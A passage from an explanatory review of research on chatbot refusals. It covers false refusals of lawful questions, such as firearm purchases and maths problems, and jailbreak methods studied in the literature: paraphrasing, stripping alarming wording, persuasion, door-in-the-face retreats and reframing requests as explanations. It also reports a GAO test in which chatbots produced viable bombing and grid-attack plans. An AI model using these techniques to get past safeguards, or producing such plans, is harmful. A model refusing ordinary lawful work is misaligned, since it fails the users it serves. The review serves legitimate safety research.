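The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that initially refused very little, and the two models went through slightly different kinds of refusal training, so comparing them means little. In each model, rewording a request without changing its meaning lowered refusals by less than one percentage point, while leaving out several details lowered them by 26 points in one model and 35 in the other.

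Part of the drop in Llama 2 arose because the model already refused fewer of the vaguer requests before the new training. After subtracting those earlier rates, the increase in refusals from training was 45 to 50 percentage points for the first three kinds of request and 29 points for the vaguest. Distance from the original request therefore still made a difference, but only for requests that had lost most of their original content.

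These results qualify the conclusion that alarming words cause the refusals. If particular words had caused them, rewording the requests should have prevented many refusals. The trained models seem to have reacted to the situation a request described. Measurements inside Llama 2 support this. When Xue and colleagues gave it a separate set of everyday requests, those it refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representation than those it answered.

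The firearm example fits this account reasonably well. A model trained to refuse help with shootings may also have learned to associate refusal with choosing a gun or confronting an intruder. The recoil question leaves out the purchase, the home and the possible confrontation, so it is not a paraphrase of the handgun question. Judging by the table, leaving out that much makes a refusal less likely. However, the rewritten requests were not second attempts after a refusal, which other experiments test directly.

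To reduce false refusals, Xue and colleagues trained the model to answer the triggers while it learned to refuse the harmful requests they came from. They compared training on 248 of these matched examples with the usual approach of adding a general collection of about 22,000 harmless requests. The results for Llama 3 are below.

| | Before refusal training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
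|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Hardest OR-Bench requests refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests from SORRY-Bench answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

A few hundred well-chosen examples reduced false refusals far more than many thousands of general ones did. The improvement was greatest in mathematics and database work, where words such as "drop" and "execute" have harmless technical meanings. The model still refused more than half of the harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, where the improvement was smaller.

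The paper says the remedy brought false refusals below their starting level, but its own figures show that refusals remained above that level in 16 of the 20 comparisons across all the models and training methods. The starting level is a poor target because the untrained Llama 3 model also answered 86% of the harmful requests.

With the remedy, Llama 3 answered 8% of the harmful requests instead of 1%, and with a training method based on rewards the figure rose from 8% to 25%. When Xue and colleagues trained on the less closely matched versions, which had details dropped, the model answered only 3% to 4% of the harmful requests but refused 55% to 60% of the everyday ones.

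These figures are evidence of how false refusals arise, but they don't show how often people meet them in practice, because no company would release a chatbot that refuses nearly every school maths problem. They do suggest that a company training a model to refuse help with shootings could try also training it to answer lawful questions about buying, storing and firing a gun.

### The sentence that opens a refusal

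The wording of refusals in training examples also matters. A typical refusal begins with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim separated the two parts in *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026). They trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones, changing only the replies to the harmful requests. Some models learned from the stock sentence alone, some from the explanation alone and some from both.

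The models trained only on the explanations made far fewer false refusals than those trained on the full replies. Llama 3.1 answered 71% of XSTest's safe questions instead of 39%, and Mistral answered 75% instead of 49%. They were also slightly less safe. On one of two sets of plainly harmful requests, Llama 3.1 complied with 6% instead of 2%, and Mistral with 6% instead of none. When Kim and Kim tested jailbreak-style requests, the two kinds of training gave almost the same results.

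Explanations worked better when they named the act in question. Llama 3.1 answered 80% of XSTest's safe questions when the explanations were specific to each request, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal. It answered 66% when they said only that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. A model that learns what is wrong with a request is presumably less likely to react to the rest of it.

Even a stock sentence that wasn't a refusal could make a model refuse safe questions. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, Llama 3.1 answered only 44% of the safe questions, almost as few as with the apology. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the figure to 55%. Repeating any fixed opening seems to teach a model to match a kind of request to a kind of reply with little regard for the details.

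Another experiment tied the effect to single words, including "shoot". Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to replies to harmful requests that contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and then tested the model on 50 harmless questions containing that word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of the harmless questions, down from 88%. Models trained with the sentence attached to other words still answered at least 88% of the "shoot" questions.

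The same experiment with "money" is less convincing. The share of harmless money questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when the sentence accompanied that word, but it also fell to 42% when the sentence accompanied any of the other four words. Each word had only 50 questions, so the fall from 82% to 76% for "kill" is a difference of three questions.

The results for "shoot" and Xue and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing made almost no difference can both hold if a model can learn to associate refusal with situations as well as words. Rewording would help a photographer who asks where to shoot a good picture, because the word "shoot" triggers the refusal. A householder asking about a pistol might be refused because of the situation, and would then have to change what the question contains.

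Current chatbots still refuse in explicit terms. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, on 200 harmful requests. The models complied fully or partly in 21% of cases, and in 2% an error message indicated that a separate filter had blocked the request. Most models justified their refusals mainly by saying that the request was morally wrong, and less often by citing their own rules. The study did not test harmless requests, but if chatbots word false refusals in the same way, a first-time gun buyer who asked a lawful question would receive a moral rebuke.

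### What measurements inside models show

A language model turns a request into long lists of numbers before it replies. Researchers can average these numbers over requests the model refuses, then subtract the average over requests it answers. The result is called a direction. The further a new request lies along this direction, the more it resembles the refused requests.

According to Joad and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely governed refusal in the models they studied. Strengthening it made a model refuse even harmless requests. This suggested a simple mechanism, which later work has complicated.

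In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and Yeo and colleagues found separate sets of internal features for the two. If they are right, a model can refuse a question even when it represents the question as harmless, so telling the chatbot that the question is innocent might not help. Refusal triggers would be one cause of such refusals, since they link harmless content directly to refusal.

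A February 2026 study by Joad and colleagues covered 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some concerned safety, such as refusals to write hate speech or help with crimes, while others had ordinary causes, such as missing information or a request for something the model cannot do. For each kind, the researchers calculated a direction from 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

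They compared the directions using a score on which 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Different samples of the same kind of refusal scored above 0.95, so the method is stable. Different kinds typically scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so a single direction does not describe every refusal. The direction for help with crimes scored 0.92 against the one for hate speech, but only 0.40 against the one for incomplete requests.

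However, the effect of strengthening a direction was nearly the same whichever one the researchers chose. They used 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, selected so that the model initially refused half of each group. In Gemma 2, strengthening any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% for harmful requests and at least 93% for harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests rose somewhat faster at weaker settings, but the gap closed as the setting increased. A company makes the same trade-off when it lowers an intent classifier's threshold.

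The directions mainly changed how the model refused. One produced replies that an AI has no body and cannot act in the world, while another produced warnings about illegality. Joad and colleagues explain the combination by a core of internal features common to all 11 kinds, plus others specific to a style or subject.

In another experiment, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests to keep the same subject but invite a different kind of refusal, such as one based on what an AI is able to do. They calculated a new direction from the rewritten requests, strengthened it in Gemma 2 and gave the model 50 harmful requests. It still refused almost all of them, and the researchers recorded the reasons it gave.

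The results were uneven. In one version, refusals citing the model's abilities or nature rose from 6 to 26 of the 50, but in another they fell from 6 to 5. An attempt to produce more refusals citing unclear requests reduced their number from 14 to 11. Joad and colleagues suggest that when a model recognises a request as harmful, it keeps refusing for safety reasons however the user phrases it.

If that is correct, it counts against the idea that rewording a request is enough to obtain forbidden content. But they offer it to explain a pattern in the reasons, and they did not measure how often the model answered reworded requests. The strengthened direction also pushed the model towards refusing, so we would expect it to keep refusing.

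They also give one pair of questions that suggests such recognition has limits. When asked about erasing evidence of a crime, the model refused on safety grounds. When the question left out the words that indicated a crime, the model asked what the user meant. It still did not help, but it no longer treated the request as harmful.

### Opinions on guns and a refused sales post

None of these experiments measured how often models falsely refuse lawful questions about firearms. Weapons appear in them mostly as a subject of requests that a model should refuse. Violence and weapons together made up 12% of the requests from which Joad and colleagues calculated their refusal directions, more than any other subject.

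In its first survey of chatbots, the Crime Prevention Research Center, an American group headed by John Lott, asked 20 chatbots 16 questions about crime and gun control and ranked the answers from liberal to conservative, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chatbots like crime, hate firearms* (2024). After a second survey that August, Lott wrote in The Federalist's *AI Chatbots Are Programmed To Spew Democrat Gun Control Narratives* (2024) that the answers had moved further left as the American election approached.

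The third survey, in December 2025, covered 13 chatbots. NRA-ILA's *AI Bias on Guns, Crime* (2026) lists the survey's seven main gun questions, which include whether laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns reduce violent crime and whether bans on assault weapons save lives. The center scored each answer from 0, the most liberal, to 4, the most conservative, with 2 as neutral. The average was 1.31, and the gun scores had not changed on average since August 2024.

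These scores measure opinions on policy, which do not determine whether a chatbot will help a gun buyer. A chatbot may favour a ban on assault weapons and still recommend a pistol for home defence, or it may refuse to recommend one despite taking no position on gun laws. None of the seven questions was a request for help with choosing, buying or using a gun.

The surveys provide only indirect evidence about refusals. In December 2025, all 13 chatbots answered the question about whether assault weapon bans save lives, with ten agreeing and three disagreeing. The chatbots may have left some questions unanswered in the first survey, since Lott spoke of bias on the questions that they did answer. A survey of refusals would have to count unanswered questions and ask the kinds of questions that ordinary gun buyers ask.

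The scoring has problems even as a measure of opinion. The chatbots Grok 4 and Solar Pro 2 apparently replied "strongly agree" when asked whether people with concealed-carry permits commit much crime, but wrote that permit holders commit crimes at extremely low rates. NRA-ILA itself points out the contradiction. Several of the questions are also partly factual, so a chatbot's score may reflect how it interprets the research as well as any political leaning.

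ChatGPT did decline to write the rifle post on 29 September 2026, as AmmoLand complained. AmmoLand and JPFO, the gun-rights group that republished the opening of its report, both have an interest in showing that AI companies treat gun owners unfairly. That interest is no reason to doubt the refusal, but it affects which cases reach the public, because a site that objects to refusals has little reason to publish the posts that ChatGPT wrote when asked.

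Chance alone could explain why ChatGPT had written AmmoLand's ammunition post but refused this one. If it had always refused 10% of such requests at random, two requests in a row would have a 9% chance of producing a success and then a refusal, and a site that asked for a post every day would get about three refusals a month.

A fair test would repeat the same request many times from new accounts, alongside a matching request to advertise another lawful product, such as a bicycle. This would measure how often ChatGPT refuses requests for gun advertising. To measure how often it refuses a householder's question about a gun for self-defence, testers would have to ask that question.

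## Controlled experiments on rewording a refused request

The answered question about recoil differed from the refused question about handguns in both its wording and what the user asked for. A single exchange cannot show which change produced the answer, but experiments can separate the two. Some researchers reword a request while keeping its aim, and others change what it asks for.

### New words for the same request

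Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, started with 100 forbidden requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. For each request, they generated about 1,000 natural-sounding questions with a related meaning, and about 1,000 plain paraphrases for comparison. They did not design any of the questions to deceive a model.

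They measured the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that end in an answer judged harmful. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the 100 original requests. The table shows its results on the reworded requests under three definitions of success.

| Wordings that had to get a harmful answer | Related questions | Plain paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in about 1,000 | 89% | 67% |
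| At least 10 in about 1,000 | 68% | 38% |
| At least 100 in about 1,000 | 8% | 6% |

The attacker succeeds on almost every request in the top row because a request counts as a success if even one of 1,000 wordings gets through. On average, 36 of the 1,000 related questions and 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases got through. Someone who tried one paraphrase at random would have got a harmful answer about 2% of the time.

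The success rate varied widely around that average from one request to another. With a 2% chance for every paraphrase, 1,000 of them would almost certainly have produced at least one harmful answer for every request. A third of the requests produced none, so the successes must have come disproportionately from requests that were easy to get answered by rewording. Chance variation in the model's answers explains few of the successes. When the researchers repeated each original request 100 times unchanged, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to only 3 of the 100 requests.

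The older GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 29 of the original requests and to about 264 of every 1,000 paraphrases. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models were trained on the original requests. If so, those models had learned to refuse the requests more reliably in their familiar form than in others, which Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation.

Some of the related questions may have asked for something slightly different from the original. The judge assessed each answer against the new question, and in a test on GPT-3.5 the success rate fell as the questions came closer in meaning to the originals. The plain paraphrases are therefore better evidence of the effect of wording alone. With GPT-4, the paraphrases succeeded for one of the ten requests about physical harm, while the related questions succeeded for all ten.

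The test sets can make models look safer than they are. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of forbidden requests widely used in safety research. Both were full of phrases that made a harmful purpose explicit. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were also nearly identical to another one in the set, so a model could get credit many times for refusing essentially the same request.

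After removing the near-duplicates, Golchin and Wetter reworded the remaining requests to take out the alarming language, but tried to keep the harmful purpose and every relevant detail. They sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-4o. They then repeated the test on a third collection, StrongREJECT, which they had not used to develop the rewording. The table gives average attack success rates.

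| Test set | Requests | Original wording | Reworded once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Models with a reputation for caution did little better than the rest. On HarmBench, the rate rose from 8.5% to 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 11% to 78.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming language caused the refusals more than harmful intent did. The size of the rise supports them, but their rewording changed more than individual words, so the removal of alarming words may not explain all of it. They also argue that real attackers' requests are seldom as blunt as those in the test sets. That is plausible, but they studied datasets rather than attackers.

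Both studies tested GPT-4o. A random paraphrase got a harmful answer from it about 2% of the time, whereas rewordings meant to disguise the request succeeded with 81% of the AdvBench requests and 89% of the HarmBench ones. The studies used different requests and grading, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very wide.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that eight downloadable models had refused and identified the word in each that contributed most to the refusal. Replacing that word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that contributed nothing changed the rate by at most 2 points.

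Xue and colleagues, in their work on refusal triggers, found that paraphrasing harmless requests made almost no difference. Part of the reason is that most words in a request have little influence, and a paraphrase may keep the influential one or replace it with another just as alarming. A user who rewords a refused question cannot tell which word matters, and that word differs between models. In the model that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely, "gun" was among the words that pushed towards refusal, though less strongly than slurs and sexual terms.

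Conversely, adding one unrelated alarming word to the end of each of 130 requests that all eight models had answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points. A company might therefore want to make its model less sensitive to single words, but this could lead the model to answer more harmful requests. Replacing the most influential word also significantly raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered.

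*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) used 10,000 prompts arranged in groups of paraphrases and found that some models accepted one phrasing of a harmless request but rejected a close paraphrase. Counting refusals does not reveal this inconsistency, because two models with the same overall refusal rate can differ in how often it happens. A user would notice the difference.

### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

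An attack success rate depends on who or what decides that an answer is harmful. Researchers can rarely read thousands of answers, so they usually use an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the purpose or an ordinary language model with grading instructions.

A judge can overcount successful attacks when an answer stays on the subject but lacks the dangerous detail. Suppose someone asks for a working method of fraud, and the model replies with three paragraphs on how common fraud is and why it succeeds. A judge that checks only whether the model refused will record a successful attack, although the user has learned nothing they could act on. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports that the researchers who built StrongREJECT found many jailbreaks with high reported success rates to be "empty" in this way.

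Golchin and Wetter tried to prevent this by grading harm and practicality separately, each on a five-point scale, and counting an attack as successful only if the answer passed on both. The practicality test excluded few answers. On HarmBench, 80.7% of answers counted as unsafe, and 79.1% as both unsafe and practical. Either nearly every unsafe answer was usable or the judge's practicality scores were too high. The judge was GPT-5.1, which had also written the rewordings.

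Gao tested four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled, 270 of them as harmful by majority vote. Gao reports how many of the harmful answers each judge caught and how often it was right when it labelled an answer harmful. Readers can use those figures to calculate the attack success rate each judge would have produced for the same answers.

| Judge | Attack success rate for the same 596 answers |
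|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% |
| HarmBench's own classifier | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and a stronger one would probably do better. Still, *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent judges differed by about 30% in the attack success rates they gave for the same two models.

The small models also reacted to surface features of the answers. When Gao added a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer and changed nothing else, the models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts.

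Overcounting is worst for the safest models, because they give the most harmless answers. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers in Gao's test. If a model gave 20 harmful answers to 1,000 forbidden requests, a judge with the same error rates would flag all or nearly all 20, plus about 156 harmless ones. The measured rate would be nearly 18% instead of 2%. The error would be smaller if most of the harmless answers were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

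Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of answers it flags as harmful that actually are. This works when harmful answers are about as common as they were in the set used to measure precision. In the example, it would only reduce 18% to 15%, which is too small a correction because precision falls when harmful answers are rarer.

Grading errors this large could easily produce a ten-point gap between two models, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 88% under a single judge. The main result of *Intent Laundering* therefore probably holds, even if the exact figures are inaccurate.

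### Giving a reason and applying pressure

A user can also leave the request unchanged and add a reason for asking, but even a respectable reason does not always help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a law office could run on its own computers, and put a statement of legal authority before each request, such as a claim that it came from a lawyer. The models refused far more often with the statement than without it. The number of refusals also depended on the wording, with one model, Apertus, refusing 34 of 200 requests under one version of the lawyer's statement and 57 of 200 under another that differed only in phrasing.

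Zhang and colleagues found something similar with single words. They chose 24 words that suggested a legitimate setting, such as an educational, professional or defensive one, and added them to requests one at a time. No group of words reliably reduced refusals. These results suggest that a householder who wants a gun for protection might not persuade a strict model by mentioning defence or a licence. However, both studies used fairly small models, and a single word gives a model far less information than an explanation would.

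Social pressure worked more consistently in an experiment by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated drugs and chemicals. Each persuasive version of the question used one of seven well-known principles of influence, such as deference to authority or a sense of shared identity, and was paired with a version of similar length and tone that left the principle out. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance and wording, or 126,000 in total.

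Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The strongest principle, commitment, raised it from 47% to 83% by having the model first answer an easier related request.

These figures appear to include partial compliance, so they do not show that the models gave full instructions half the time. The judge used three grades, and partial compliance covered answers that named ingredients but withheld quantities or temperatures. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes the published rates as compliance "in some capacity", which would include such answers. Meincke and colleagues also chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so the rates are weak evidence about requests that a model refuses firmly.

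Compliance with the matched versions without persuasion ranged from 19% to 57% across the seven principles, although they all asked about the same six substances. The way the researchers set the scene therefore changed compliance by up to 38 percentage points before they applied any persuasion, more than twice the average effect of the persuasion.

### Asking for less after a refusal

In all these experiments, the user wanted the same thing from both versions of a request. Someone who narrows a request wants less the second time. Psychologists have studied this in people for fifty years as the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person makes a large request, expects a refusal and then asks for something smaller. Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the persuasion study, published the original experiment with colleagues in 1975. Half of the people who had refused a large favour agreed to a smaller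 one, compared with 17% of those who were asked only for the smaller one. Later reviews confirmed the effect but found it to be small.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested whether the door-in-the-face technique works on nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 60 smaller requests each asked for one negative opinion about a kind of institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about problems it has known of for years. In that example, the larger request asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed.

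Every conversation ended with the smaller request, and there were four conditions:

- The user asked for the opinion directly.
- The user first made the larger version of the same request.
- The user first asked a harmless factual question on the same subject.
- The user first made a larger request on an unrelated subject.

Jordan ran each question ten times in each condition, for 600 conversations per model and condition. Two judge models, neither made by the tested model's company, graded the final answer without seeing the earlier part of the conversation. An answer counted as compliance only if both judges marked it as giving what the user had asked for. The table shows the share of smaller requests that each model answered.

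| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
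| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The figures for the unrelated request come from a second run, in which the models' direct rates were within about two points of those in the first.

Opus 5 answered 65.8% of the smaller requests when they followed the larger version, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Compliance also rose on three other Anthropic models. It fell by 15.5 points on GPT-5.6 sol, 16 points on Haiku 4.5 and 23 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the changes on the remaining two models were too small to distinguish from chance. Capability does not explain the split, since Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered similar shares when asked directly, yet the larger version raised compliance on Opus 5 and lowered it on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

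On Haiku 4.5, the larger request lowered compliance compared with a direct question. If Jordan had compared it only with a harmless opening question, the technique would have appeared to work, because the harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models.

The unrelated request tests whether the user has to be asking for less of the same thing, or whether any earlier refusal has the same effect. The related request led to more compliance than the unrelated one on every model, by between 0.7 and 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant on seven of the nine. Retreating from a refused request therefore seems to help in itself. An earlier refusal of an unrelated request raised compliance by 17 points on Opus 5 and 11 on Opus 4.5, but lowered it significantly on five other models. On Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this drop was larger than the gain from retreating.

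The headline figure for Opus 5 needs correcting because the model did not always refuse the larger request. Both judges recorded a full refusal in only 57.5% of the conversations. In the rest, it often supplied part of the ranking, and sometimes all of it, then nearly always answered the smaller request. After a full refusal, it answered the smaller request 42.3% of the time. That is 13 points above the direct rate, but the difference understates the gain because the questions whose larger version Opus 5 refused were generally ones it seldom answered directly. On comparable questions, Jordan finds a gain of 27 to 34 points, depending on how the questions are weighted.

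Jordan attributes the result to a model's tendency to stay consistent with its previous reply. A model that refused to rank every advertising agency because it had no objective basis can still give one hedged opinion without contradicting itself, whereas writing even a smaller harmful program would contradict its refusal to write a harmful one. The experiment measured only behaviour, so this explanation is a guess, but it makes a prediction that Jordan's other data can test.

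### Requests that a model refuses elsewhere

The 60 opinion questions are unusual among refused requests because the models nearly always declined them on the grounds that answering would have meant guessing, not because the requests were harmful. Jordan therefore also tried the technique on refusals from ten public test sets, which contain the kinds of request used in earlier studies of false refusal.

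Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts, then asked each refused prompt four more times, excluding the openly harmful ones, and kept those that the model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. These made up only 2% to 15% of each model's refusals, so a user who repeats a refused question will usually get another refusal. The selection left 399 model-prompt pairs.

The door-in-the-face technique did not significantly increase any model's compliance on these prompts. The largest increase was 4 points, on GPT-5 mini. Compliance fell by 13 points on Opus 5, though with only 30 prompts that could be chance. In conversations where the model had refused the larger request, compliance fell by 16 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 on Gemini 3 Flash.

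The two sets of requests differ in what a full answer would give the user. An opinion about an advertising agency is only something to read, while most of the refused test prompts asked for something the user could put to use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. In a separate comparison across six models, the technique raised compliance by about 20 points for requests seeking only an opinion or explanation, and lowered it by about 12 points for requests seeking usable content. Each of those conversations ran only once, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

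### From instructions to explanation

Jordan then had language models rewrite 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and sent each new version to the original target model four times in fresh conversations. The model answered all four times for 263 of the 265 requests. The expected number was about 29 if rewriting had made no difference. Counting disagreement between the judges as a failure lowers the result from 263 to 257.

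This result is the closest in the literature to the firearm example, and it has two very different readings.

On one reading, a single change of wording got past the filter 99% of the time. Explanations are not automatically safe, since a detailed account of how a fraud works may contain most of what the refused instructions would have contained. Glukhov and colleagues' mosaic argument also applies to anyone who collects several such accounts. Jordan's figures cannot rule this out, because the judges recorded only whether the model had answered the new question, not whether its explanation included the refused steps.

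On the other reading, the models properly answered a different request, because the user was now asking for an explanation rather than a script or template. OpenAI's policy on violence also distinguishes explanation from operational content. Refusing the explanation as well would be a false refusal.

The second reading fits these 265 requests better. Jordan had excluded the openly harmful prompts, and the models had already answered every original request at least once. A user could have obtained the usable content by asking again, so the explanation was hardly a way round a firm prohibition. The first reading would be more likely for requests that a model always refuses for good reason, but the experiment did not include those.

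Golchin and Wetter graded each answer against the harmful aim of the original request, not the reworded one. Grading the 263 explanations in the same way could settle much of the matter, because the scores would show whether the models had revealed what they first refused.

The experiment also lacks a comparison group of paraphrases that still ask for usable content, so some of the change could come from removing alarming words when the request was turned into a question about a topic. Xue and colleagues' results make it doubtful that an ordinary paraphrase would have come close to 263 out of 265, but they used different models and requests.

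The study gives a clearer prediction for the second question in the firearm exchange than for the first. Comparing the recoil of two calibres is an explanation, and the models nearly always answered requests for explanations, at least in a fresh conversation. Some models might be less willing when the earlier refusal is in the same conversation, as GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were with the opinion questions. The size of that effect could easily have changed since Jordan collected the data in August 2026, because eight of the nine models had no fixed version and their companies could alter them at any time.

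The handgun question resembles the 60 opinion questions more than the 265 rewritten ones, because it asks for one choice from a category and a full answer would be a few sentences of advice. But the opinion questions concerned institutions, and the models declined them for lack of evidence. A strict filter that blocks a question about buying a pistol does so because of possible danger, and Jordan did not test any advice about weapons.

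Explaining the purpose might not have helped either. Jordan compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit, and Haiku 4.5 refused 75% of those that would help other people and 77% of those that would help the user. A householder who mentioned the children's safety to a similar model might still have been refused, and might have done better by asking about recoil.

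## Undercover tests of public chatbots

In most of the laboratory experiments, researchers sent requests straight to a model and had a program grade the replies. The public uses a finished product, which includes everything the company has added to the model. Several organisations have tested these products by having people pose as ordinary users. These tests cover the whole product, but they involve far fewer trials than the experiments.

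### Four chatbots and two kinds of attack

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, ran the test most directly relevant to rewording. GAO dated its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to look into malicious uses of AI.

GAO selected ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular chatbots in April 2026 according to usage statistics. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled them Platforms A to D in the results, without revealing which was which.

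*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. Their first prompts were prewritten, based on material from NIST, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, and failed on all four chatbots.

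The investigators then improvised follow-up prompts based on each chatbot's replies. They had planned to end each test once the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four chatbots produced such information in less than 12 hours. Each suggested a method and specific locations, and three also suggested when to attack. GAO withheld the prompts and described its methods only as "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

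A laboratory test that stopped after the prewritten prompts would have recorded an attack success rate of zero for all four products. Companies can train their models to refuse published prompts, and Addepalli and colleagues suspected this had happened with the requests in their study. The improvised prompts were new to the chatbots, and the investigators could adapt each one to the previous reply. GAO's test cannot show whether the novelty of the prompts or the ability to adapt them mattered more.

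The test is also weak evidence of how often such an attempt would succeed. Investigators tested each chatbot only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports. If their approach worked only half the time, they would still succeed with all four chatbots in one test out of 16. The result is still good evidence that a persistent user could get past these products' safeguards in spring 2026.

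### What GAO meant by a viable plan

GAO checked its results much more thoroughly than laboratory researchers can with an automated judge. Its investigators consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad and a director at an association of electric companies. They found and photographed materials that the chatbots had suggested, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited some of the locations. They did not build a device, and they left some steps unchecked because of safety concerns and limited time.

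GAO called a plan viable if someone "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided". This definition covers whether a person could attempt the attack, but its success would still depend on things like the weather, traffic and the police.

The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one had roads in the wrong places and another did not account for high walls. According to Brinsa, a third was set for a date when the venue had no event. GAO still judged the information sufficient in all four cases. Its investigators noticed some of the errors when they visited the sites, and an attacker could presumably do the same.

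None of the information was new. GAO says the harm came from speed, because the chatbots assembled the information into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That comparison is plausible, but all four tests used a chatbot, so GAO did not measure how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. GAO also notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Professional investigators pretending to be novices may work faster than real novices.

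Even so, 12 hours is a short delay compared with the two weeks or more that the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case would spend. The safeguards of spring 2026 would not have made a real novice give up unless that person took many times longer than GAO's investigators.

Account enforcement did not stop the investigators from getting the information either. One company suspended their account, but only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after the tests, and GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

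### Three poor replies out of 325

OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and that three fell short of its current policy expectations. GAO nevertheless judged that the conversations had produced a viable plan.

Both findings can be correct. OpenAI counted replies, while GAO assessed what the user had obtained by the end. A user can ignore any number of refusals if a few replies contain the dangerous details. Suppose each reply has a small, independent chance of revealing something it should not. The table shows how likely a user is to receive at least one such reply.

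| Replies received | 1 in 100 replies is bad | 1 in 1,000 is bad | 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 325 | 96% | 28% | 3% |

At a failure rate of 1%, at least one failure in 325 replies is almost certain. To keep that chance below 10%, a company would have to reduce the rate to about 1 in 3,100. Real replies are not independent, and a tester who learns from each one will probably do better than the figures in the table.

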